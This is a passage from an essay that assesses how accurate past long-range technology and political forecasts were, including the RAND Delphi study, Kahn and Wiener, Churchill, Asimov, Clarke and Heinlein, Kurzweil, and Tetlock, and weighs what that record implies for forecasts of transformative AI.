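| Small errors compound | Weak if many different events could cause a break | Strong | Strong for details, weaker for averages |
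| Tarsney: later events erase effects | None | None | Limited to whether a particular difference lasts |

A longer horizon also makes it safer to predict that a break will come, but harder to describe the world after it. If the chance of a break is a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one is 39% over fifty years and 87% over two hundred. This helps only if we already have a reasonable estimate of the annual chance, and counting past breaks did not give a firm one.

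A single figure for the economy of the 2070s would hide most of this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 61% chance that growth stays at 3% a year for fifty years, and a 39% chance that it jumps to 30% halfway through. Output would end up either 4.4 times or about 1,500 times its present level. The probability-weighted average is nearly 600 times, which is a bad forecast of either outcome.

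## How accurate were organised technology forecasts made decades ahead?

Since the 1960s, research institutes have published long lists of technology forecasts, and many of the target dates have now passed. These lists are better evidence than famous single predictions because they include the failures. They are still less informative about the limits of foresight than one might hope, largely because of how forecasters worded them and how later researchers scored them.

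*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

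### Fifty years ahead from 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an experiment in forecasting up to fifty years ahead. It took place at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that grew out of the US Air Force's research arm. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 experts, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

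The experiment used the *Delphi* method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately instead of meeting. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Between rounds, the experts saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons behind them, and could then revise their own. Gordon and Helmer hoped the method would stop famous or eloquent people from swaying the others.

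For most events, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert thought the event had an even chance of happening. They reported the median year and the range containing the middle half of the answers. Over successive rounds, this range typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width.

Even so, the experts still disagreed widely about distant events. If the median date was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ranged from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. For a median date of 2000, that means 1988 to 2024. The experts also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. This was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they gave it an even chance, so an event with an even chance by 2000 would have reached 90% only around 2029.

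The table compares some of the panels' forecasts with what happened. The brackets show the middle half of the answers.

| Forecast | Median answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A global system of communication satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | Satellites covered the whole world by 1969 |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes becomes feasible | 2000 (1990–2010) | French doctors reported an early success in 2000 |
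| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | Still no commercial fusion power station |
| Substantial control over regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests printed in English | 1990 (1984–2000) | No machine could do this by 2000 |
| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.2 billion |

The space forecasts were much too optimistic. Gordon and Helmer's summary of them included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. The experts wrote when the American space budget was growing fast, but it began to shrink a few years later.

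The population panel's forecast for 2000 was about 18% too low. The doomsday formula of 1960 was 12% too high for the same year, so a crude extrapolation was more accurate than the experts over nearly four decades. The panel correctly predicted that growth would slow, which was impossible under the formula, but it expected too much slowing. It forecast a population of around 8 billion in 2100, a level the world reached in 2022.

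The automation panel expected automation of office work and services to displace a quarter of the workforce by the mid-to-late 1970s. A third of its members thought automation would bring social upheaval. American unemployment stayed below 10% throughout the 1970s. This does not strictly refute the forecast, because displaced workers can find other jobs, but it fits Wise's finding that people are worse at predicting effects.

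A median date from a Delphi study is the year by which the experts gave an event an even chance of happening, but it is easy to misread as a claim that the event will happen by then. If half the events in such a study had happened by their median dates, the experts would have been well *calibrated*, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened. The same 50% hit rate would have been a bad result for anyone who had called those events very likely.

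### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist who left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. It lists a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

For Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds judged the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes their scoring. Each judge gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

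1. a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. a good prediction that had come true
3. something that had not happened yet but still might
4. simply wrong
5. a prediction so odd that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking

A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

This scale combines whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, it would pass with an average of 2, even though half the judges thought the innovation had not occurred. If five judges gave it a 2 and three gave it a 3, it would fail, although most judges thought the innovation had occurred. The judges also differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had occurred.

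The overall result does not seem to depend much on the panel, though. Hines, a professional futurist, judged the same hundred forecasts himself and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defences against ballistic missiles. RAND's experts had also expected effective ground-launched missile defences by 1984. The two lists came from the same decade and from overlapping circles of American defence researchers, so their shared mistakes are not independent evidence about forecasters in general.

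A score of 45 out of 100 could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the forecasts were and how sure Kahn and Wiener were of them. They wrote that, for each innovation, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred would happen, they expected five to ten failures and got about 55.

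Muehlhauser finds it hard to believe that anyone was so confident about such radical predictions, but he thinks this reading is right because of a second list in the book. Kahn and Wiener described the 25 innovations on that list as "less likely" and as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Each of the hundred innovations on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83%. On either reading, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident.

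The mistakes in these forecasts were probably related, however. Many assumed that governments would keep paying for very large projects and that the public would accept whatever engineers could build. If one such assumption fails, dozens of forecasts can fail together, so a hundred forecasts are weaker evidence about anyone's judgement than they appear. Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. They thought the most surprising outcome over such a long period would be no surprises at all.

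### Larger samples

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues collected forecasts from many sources and tested whether nine features affected their accuracy. They found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

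This work grew out of research for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline to compare new forecasting methods against. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an early version checked 310 forecasts. In 2012 Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended it. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 of them specific and complete enough to assess, and verified 1,055. The results therefore leave out more than half of the extracted forecasts. Those forecasts may well have been less accurate, because it is easier to find evidence that a product reached the market than that it never did.

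Mullins found that six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a theoretical random guess. But it is hard to say how well a random guess would do at predicting technology. Someone who guesses at random whether a governing party will lose, keep or strengthen its majority will be right a third of the time. A forecast that a technology will arrive in 2020 has no fixed list of alternatives, so researchers have to decide which dates the guesser may choose from.

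That choice can make long-range forecasts look worse than chance. Suppose a forecast counts as correct if it falls within six years of the true date, and experts are correct 20% of the time. Someone who picks a random year in the next forty will be right about 30% of the time (12/40) if the event happens well inside that period, and so will beat the experts. If the guess can be any year in the next hundred, the success rate falls to about 12% and the same experts look good. The forty-year limit also gives the guesser an unfair advantage, because it reveals that the event will happen in that time. Experts have to work that out for themselves, which may be the hardest part of forecasting the date.

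Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, is not convinced by the random-guess models in these studies. He thinks a fair comparison needs questions with a complete set of mutually exclusive answers, which long-range forecasting exercises have rarely used. A result below chance may therefore show only that the researchers' model overestimates how often random guesses would be right.

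Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up for Open Philanthropy, where he worked. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 long-term forecasts and test whether their method, time frame or subject affected their accuracy. Her team publicly registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. But Muehlhauser found this study difficult to learn from too, partly because the original forecasts had so many faults.

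Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army's research laboratory, reported a more favourable result in 2018. They studied predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects. Muehlhauser says their paper shares many of the weaknesses he describes. It also appeared two years before the target date, so they had to judge some technologies still in development.

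### Why the record is hard to learn from

Muehlhauser began by looking for a large study of varied forecasts made ten or more years ahead that would show how far he could trust such forecasts. He concluded that past exercises teach little, for seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague for anyone to judge.
2. Some precise forecasts are still hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found had no figures for that exact year.
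3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and badly overconfident if they claimed 90%.
4. There is usually no simple method to compare them with, such as extending a trend or polling educated people at the time, so nobody knows how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters often had little reason to aim for accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in the most prominent studies ever went back to check the results.
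6. Few studies can show why one group of forecasts did better than another, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random.
7. Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts people need now. Muehlhauser wanted to know how far to trust predictions about the results of charitable grants, which his colleagues often wrote quickly and about events with no clear precedent.

One of his examples of a checkable forecast, from 1967, was that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that it makes sense only for nuclear power, so even this forecast needs some interpretation. The Community's six original members had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, so the forecast was about four times the actual figure. It required growth of nearly 17% a year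 for thirty years, but capacity grew by about 11% a year.

Muehlhauser contrasts this with a 1964 forecast that by 2000, automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks what counts as a high-IQ machine, and whether one that did well on IQ tests but nothing else would qualify.

The sentence became vague when Gordon and Helmer turned the answers to their questionnaire into a readable summary of the world in 2000. The questionnaire itself was much clearer. In an early version, they asked when machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the median answer was decades later than 1990. They then asked instead about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the last round they specified that "understand" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with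 diagrams, so a machine that could do nothing else would have counted. On this wording, the median forecast of 1990 was wrong, and so was 2000, the later end of the middle range.

Muehlhauser gives another 1964 forecast as "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988". In Gordon and Helmer's report, each expert estimated the year by which this had an even chance of happening, and the middle half of those estimates ran from 1972 to 1988. Anyone who scored Muehlhauser's version would therefore be scoring a much bolder forecast than the panel made. His broader complaint still holds, because neither version specifies how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

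Some forecasters had aims other than accuracy. If a warning about war or unemployment leads people to prevent it, the forecast was useful even though it turned out wrong. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) says a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That may be a fair way to judge a planning exercise, but it doesn't measure how well anyone foresees the world fifty years ahead.

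Muehlhauser thought that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political judgement came closest to avoiding these problems, although most of the forecasts Tetlock had reported by 2019 covered only a few years.

### Do any patterns survive these faults?

Forecasts about computing and communication were more accurate than others in all three assessments that compared fields. About 80% of those on Kahn and Wiener's list were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Fye and colleagues found higher accuracy for computers and robotics but could not explain it from their data. Kott and Perconti also found higher accuracy for information technology.

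Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology. As computing became cheaper and more capable, more people could afford to experiment with it, and their inventions helped keep the trend going. He therefore advises forecasters to look for fields with this kind of feedback.

The 80% figure may instead reflect mainly how quickly electronics advanced. Kahn and Wiener made a hundred forecasts, all of them that something would happen. If people predict that nearly every promising idea will succeed, their hit rate in each field will match the share of ideas that succeed there. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observes that someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than came. Electronics was the one field where they would have expected too little.

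To show foresight, forecasters would also have had to identify the computing ideas that would fail. This ability to separate what happens from what does not is called *discrimination*, and a list of only "very likely" innovations can't measure it. Kahn and Wiener's second list, of 25 innovations, could have allowed a rough test. If far fewer than 45% of those had arrived by 2000, the two men would at least have known which of their ideas were more likely to happen.

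Accuracy also seems to depend on the method. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. One plausible explanation is that an engineer may know a device is feasible without knowing who will pay for it, while a cost trend can help predict when it will become affordable. The better timing may also arise because forecasters use quantitative methods where they already have a series of past data, and well-measured quantities may be easier to predict. The finding therefore does not show that giving the experts a trend line would have made their dates more accurate.

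If the difference is real, it supports treating whether a break will come and when it will come as separate questions. We should then give more weight to experts' prediction that machines will eventually do most human work than to the year they name. The support is limited because most of the forecasts in these studies were about particular devices and capabilities, which are much easier to picture than a transformation of the whole economy.

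Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is surprising because many forecasts from the 1960s were too optimistic. One possible reason is that a timing error can't be measured until the event happens. A forecast of fusion power by 1986 is already forty years out, but its final error is still unknown. If researchers compare dates only for events that have occurred, they leave out the most overoptimistic forecasts and make the errors look more balanced than they are.

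## Did well-known futurists foresee the large changes of their century?

Winston Churchill (1931), in his magazine essay *Fifty Years Hence*, described two ways to forecast the world fifty years ahead. A historian looks for a past period that resembles the present and expects what came next to happen again, while a scientist extends recent developments into the near future. He thought only the scientist's method still worked, because nothing in earlier history resembled the century just past. With that method he could predict inventions "with some assurance", but he could only guess how people would react to them.

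The title sets the date at 1981, although Churchill tied only a few of his statements to it. The table scores his main predictions.

| Churchill's prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives that can annihilate whole nations | The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons by the 1960s | Right |
| New strains of microbes do much of our chemistry | Factories used them to make penicillin from the 1940s and human insulin from about 1980 | Right |
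| Rooms linked by wireless telephone and television | Video calls were rare until the 2000s | Right but late |
| Chicken breasts and wings grown without the chicken | Singapore allowed the first sales of meat grown from cells in 2020, and the market is still tiny | Right but late |
| Control of nuclear energy, with effects far greater than the steam engine's | Nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s, but none uses fusion | Right about the source, wrong so far about the effects |
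| Human development from conception to birth outside the body | Doctors have managed only the first days, since 1978 | Wrong so far |
| No more reason to live in cities | More than half of all people have lived in urban areas since about 2007 | Wrong |

By 1981, two of the seven predictions had clearly come true. Two more have done so since, so extending the deadline by forty years doubles his score.

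Churchill's physics was good. He wrote that fusing the hydrogen in a pound of water would drive a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. That much water contains about 50 grams of hydrogen, and fusion turns 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, enough to run the engine for about sixteen months. But he couldn't tell from the amount of energy how hard it would be to build a reactor.

He did not mention electronic computers, but he expected people to want artificial workers and looked to biology to supply them. He had in mind the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", and thought such beings "may well be possible within fifty years". They would be grown under glass, with minds stunted so that they would tend machines and want nothing else.

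Churchill was a lenient judge of forecasts. He declared that six couplets of Tennyson's poem "Locksley Hall" had already come true, citing air warfare and the League of Nations. Tennyson also predicted an end to war in those couplets, but the Second World War began eight years after Churchill's claim. The Roots of Progress' *Winston Churchill, futurist* is similarly lenient in crediting Churchill with predicting the internet, since he described something closer to a video call.

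### Three science-fiction writers

People remember Churchill's essay partly because some of it came true. Karnofsky wanted a sample that nobody had picked for its accuracy, so in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. They are famous for their stories, so he had only their non-fiction scored.

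Arb Research, a small research firm, did the work in about eight weeks in 2022. It collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous, which included near misses. They also graded its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same man's dated predictions. The results below cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead, and "hard" means a difficulty of 4 or 5.

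| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as misses | Hard predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov's successes are the most impressive. In 1964, he wrote that by 2014 people would read documents and passages from books on the screens of their phones, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. In a report also published in 1964, RAND's space panel expected a crewed landing by 2000. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

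Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their hard predictions than on the rest, which is odd if the grades measure difficulty. A judge who knows that a prediction came true may be more inclined to rate it as difficult. Nearly all of Heinlein's hard predictions failed, as one would expect of hard predictions.

Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine", and would accept "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) similarly judged the record not great but not terrible.

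Karnofsky also thinks the comparison is harsh on present forecasts of transformative AI. The three writers predicted casually, giving no probabilities and little reasoning. The AI forecasts he relies on draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, written by people who had practised putting numbers on their uncertainty. Even if that effort added nothing, he argues, a prediction as likely to come true as Asimov's, about one in two, would deserve serious attention.

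That last step works only if a forecast of a break resembles the predictions that Arb scored. Most of those predictions, like the forecasts on the 1960s lists, were about particular devices or capabilities, so Asimov's hit rate may be far too high an estimate of the chance that a forecast of a break is right.

### A much lower score

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, kept those with predictions old enough to check, and graded the predictions as written. If a prediction joined several claims with "and", all of them had to be true. He did not score statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could contradict them.

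Of the futurists Luu could score, Patrick Dixon, a business writer, did best, with 10% of his predictions correct. Kurzweil got 7%, or 4 out of 59, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for roughly the first half of a 1997 book. Three others had made few predictions whose dates had passed, and Luu found none of those correct. Alvin Toffler, who wrote the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, was mostly too vague to score.

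Luu attributes these results largely to futurists applying one big idea to subjects they barely understood. Kaku's big idea was quantum physics, and he expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 because it was not "quantum" enough. Several others extended exponential trends with great confidence. Toffler pointed to fast growth in population, the economy and the speed of travel just before that growth slowed.

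Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's figures, it was rising by only about 0.2 years annually in the United States. The rate would have had to increase fivefold for Kurzweil's prediction to come true, rather than double as he thought.

Even a real trend can lead to a wrong forecast. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but did not foresee that they would make the extra lines unnecessary.

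Luu also looked at people with better records. Steve Yegge, a programmer, got half of nine predictions about his own industry right, mostly over five to ten years. Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders anticipated much of how the internet would develop in memos they wrote in the 1990s. Luu thinks they did better because they knew their subject in depth.

This part of Luu's study is weaker because he chose these people from memory, knowing they had done well. Wise found that American predictions made before 1940 were no more accurate when they came from experts in the subject. Luu himself cites Steve Ballmer, who had Microsoft's inside knowledge and still said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning significant market share.

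### What Luu thinks Karnofsky got wrong

Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Karnofsky left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, but Luu thinks a near miss is still a miss. Counting all of them as misses, as the table does, lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%. Karnofsky also describes Heinlein's score as "closer to 35%", although his table shows 32%.

Some of the predictions that Arb marked as clearly right were also barely predictions. Luu would have excluded, for example, a string of questions about how computers might affect professional sport and a statement that computers "may well" help people to be creative.

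This is a fair complaint, but leaving out hedged statements would remove some failures too. Arb marked Clarke wrong for a 1960 passage about factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea. The passage begins "One can imagine, perhaps before the end of this century", so Luu's rule would probably exclude it as well. It is therefore unclear how far a strict count would lower Clarke's score.

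Luu also disputes the idea that today's forecasters do better because they work harder. He examined one of the reports Karnofsky relies on, which uses a model to estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2100. The estimate ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much the price of computing falls, and the person who estimated that price drop was not an expert on computer hardware. Luu thinks a long report built around such a guess deserves less trust than a bare guess, because the report hides the uncertainty.

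If he is right, the thousands of hours that Karnofsky mentions are poor evidence of accuracy. But they do make the assumptions visible, which allowed Luu to find the one that mattered, something nobody could do with Heinlein's predictions.

### One forecaster, several scores

The widest disagreement is over Kurzweil. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. By his count, 115 were correct and 12 were off by only a year or two, which together give the 86% that his admirers quote.

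Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the same book's predictions, first for 2009 and later for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* gives the percentages for the 2019 predictions.

| Judge | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% correct or nearly so |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | About as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false |
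| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false, 52% false |
| Luu | 59, for various dates up to 2019 | 7% correct |

These scores do not all cover the same predictions. Luu used Wikipedia's summaries of Kurzweil's work, and many of the failures he counted were predictions for 2019, which were not yet due when Kurzweil claimed 86%. But Kurzweil and the volunteers judged the same forecasts for 2009 and reached very different scores.

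One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu scores this as 0 out of 1 because only the book-sized computers came true. A more generous judge could treat it as four predictions, accept a smartphone as roughly the size of a credit card, and give him 2 out of 4.

Splitting predictions into separate statements can also give credit for trivial ones. A volunteer commenting on Armstrong's first exercise, *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but right for adding that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Another comment quotes Kurzweil defending his prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He argued that a device with a multi-core chip contains several computers.

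Luu thinks even the volunteers' 12% for 2019 is too high, because it pools all the ratings although some volunteers skipped questions. He prefers to average the ratings for each prediction, and then only 3 of the 105 count as true. But the 34 volunteers gave 3,078 of a possible 3,570 ratings, so the skipped questions probably had little effect on the result. Averaging also pushes disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, which lowers the number counted as false as well as the number counted as true. By Luu's method, 32 of the 105 (30%) count as false, compared with 52% in the pooled count.

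Far more of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 failed than came true. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", which seems generous for the 2019 predictions but reasonable for the 2009 ones.

### Revolutions that did not come, and some that did

Most of the failures were predictions of too much change too soon. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected the next generation to have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in 2000, at ordinary prices, and supplies about 9% now.

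The physicist Gerard O'Neill thought earlier futurists had overestimated social change and underestimated technology, especially spaceflight. Correcting for this, he predicted in 1981 that there would be many space colonies by about 2010, with more under construction every year, but fewer than a thousand people have ever been to space. He may have been right about the futurists he had read, but the trend changed just as he began to rely on it.

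In March 1964, a group of American academics, writers and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They warned that one of the three revolutions, "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines, would soon produce almost everything with little human labour, and they asked the government to guarantee everyone an income. Five years later Jacque Fresco, one of Luu's futurists, wrote that a fully automated America could probably provide $100,000 a year for life by 1979, in return for a few hours' work a week over five years. He doubted the country would move that quickly. Instead, the number of Americans in work nearly doubled, from about 69 million in 1964 to 137 million in 2000.

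Pessimists did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed the date to "1970s and 1980s".

Futurists also missed large changes while they were watching for others. One was women's move into paid work, which changed family life in most rich countries. Women made up more than half of the workers America added between 1964 and 2000. Neither Ehrlich nor the electrical engineers who calculated a doomsday in 2026 expected birth rates to fall as far as they did. The designer Buckminster Fuller thought that China and India would matter only as consumers of goods, not as producers, but China is now the world's largest manufacturer.

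Scoring a list of predictions can't show which large changes a forecaster missed, because there are no predictions about them to score. Arb's and Luu's percentages therefore reflect wrong predictions but not omissions. Churchill isn't marked down for leaving out the computer, and Malthus wouldn't be for leaving out coal.

### What this means for a forecast about AI

The claim that AI will soon do most human work is the kind of prediction that has a bad record. Informed people predicted abundant atomic energy, space settlement and the end of work, and none arrived on time. If we treat these as three failures in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next such prediction a 1 in 5 chance of coming true. If a fuller search found ten failures and no successes, the chance would be 1 in 12. These figures are crude, because the rule starts from an even chance and the result depends on which predictions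 we count, but both are well below the 1 in 2 that Karnofsky takes from Asimov.

These past forecasts are also only a starting point for judging forecasts about AI. The people who signed the 1964 memorandum were extrapolating from computers that could do very little of the work, whereas today's forecasters can test systems that already do some of it. Forecasts of space colonies and nearly free electricity failed largely because building things stayed expensive, so a sceptic should ask whether something similar could keep AI from doing most jobs at a low enough cost.

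The AI forecast and the memorandum are also partly the same prediction. If machines do most jobs by the 2060s, historians will probably decide that the memorandum was right but the change came later than predicted, and they might say the same of Churchill's prediction about chicken. Karnofsky makes a similar point about Kurzweil, who will look prescient but early if AI brings a break this century, and badly wrong if it does not. Anyone who argues that AI will not bring a break because these forecasts failed is therefore assuming part of the conclusion.

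Selective memory distorts both lists. People retell the story of an expert who dismissed something that later succeeded, as Ballmer dismissed the iPhone, but not the thousands of correct dismissals of products that failed. They also remember vivid failed predictions, such as the space colony, better than dull ones. Successful predictions are forgotten too, because once everyone has a phone that shows documents, it takes some effort to see that predicting one in 1964 was difficult.

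Fame probably also affects who gets scored. A futurist can become well known by making bold claims, so Wikipedia's list may contain unusually reckless people. The sample of science-fiction writers may be biased the opposite way, if readers stopped reading those whose imagined futures had come to look silly. A futurist can even build a reputation on a poor record because, as Luu points out, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise.

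The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's study. He had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's unrealistic claims. Luu notes that this method can't predict a big change until the change is already very likely. An eighteenth-century bettor who used this method would have sided with Adam Smith on the limits to growth and kept winning for decades.

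## What has been forecast well over 25 to 50 years?

When most things on a list will stay the same, picking out the few that will change takes more skill than predicting no change for all of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock set experts this harder task in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his main study of political forecasting, and by 2022 he could score their forecasts 25 years out. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes the results.

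### Bombs and borders

The forecasters considered 21 candidates each year, nearly all of them countries. For each one, they estimated the chance that it would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes by secession, force or negotiation.

Tetlock chose these topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. He avoided questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. He wanted topics where change was rare but possible, which in practice meant that 5% to 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Three of the nuclear candidates counted as changes: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders changed.

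*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same researchers' reply to commentators, measures discrimination by AUC, or "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The reply also uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

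| | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years | Brier at 5 years | Brier at 25 years | Brier at 25 years from the base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the error of a hypothetical forecaster who gave every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that later changed. This base rate is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known it in advance. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the error of this forecaster. They had given an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the rest, while the generalists had given 52% and 13%. On borders, the forecasters only just beat the base rate, and specialists did no better than generalists.

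Tetlock's main study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, found that specialists struggled to beat well-informed outsiders and simple extrapolation, and that accuracy fell with distance. It concentrated on forecasts of up to five years and had no data on whether anyone could forecast accurately further ahead, so it did not show that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, although people often say it did. Tetlock is partly to blame for the confusion, because he and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that accuracy in that study had declined toward chance by five years out. In the long-range exercise, even the border forecasts were still well above chance after 25 years.

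That refutes the claim as a general rule, but it is little evidence of how good long-range forecasting usually is. Only 13 people took part in 1988 (four of them nuclear specialists) and 34 in 1997 (eleven specialists). They spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points.

The small number of events is a bigger problem. The AUC of 0.98 at 5 years depends on one event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. The AUC of 0.97 at 25 years depends on three countries, two of them rivals that tested within weeks of each other. So the AUC could easily have stayed almost the same between 5 and 25 years just because of which countries these were.

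The political scientist Paul Poast was encouraged that the forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly. But he also points out in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that the events were uncommon. Someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92% of the time on nuclear weapons and 85% on borders.

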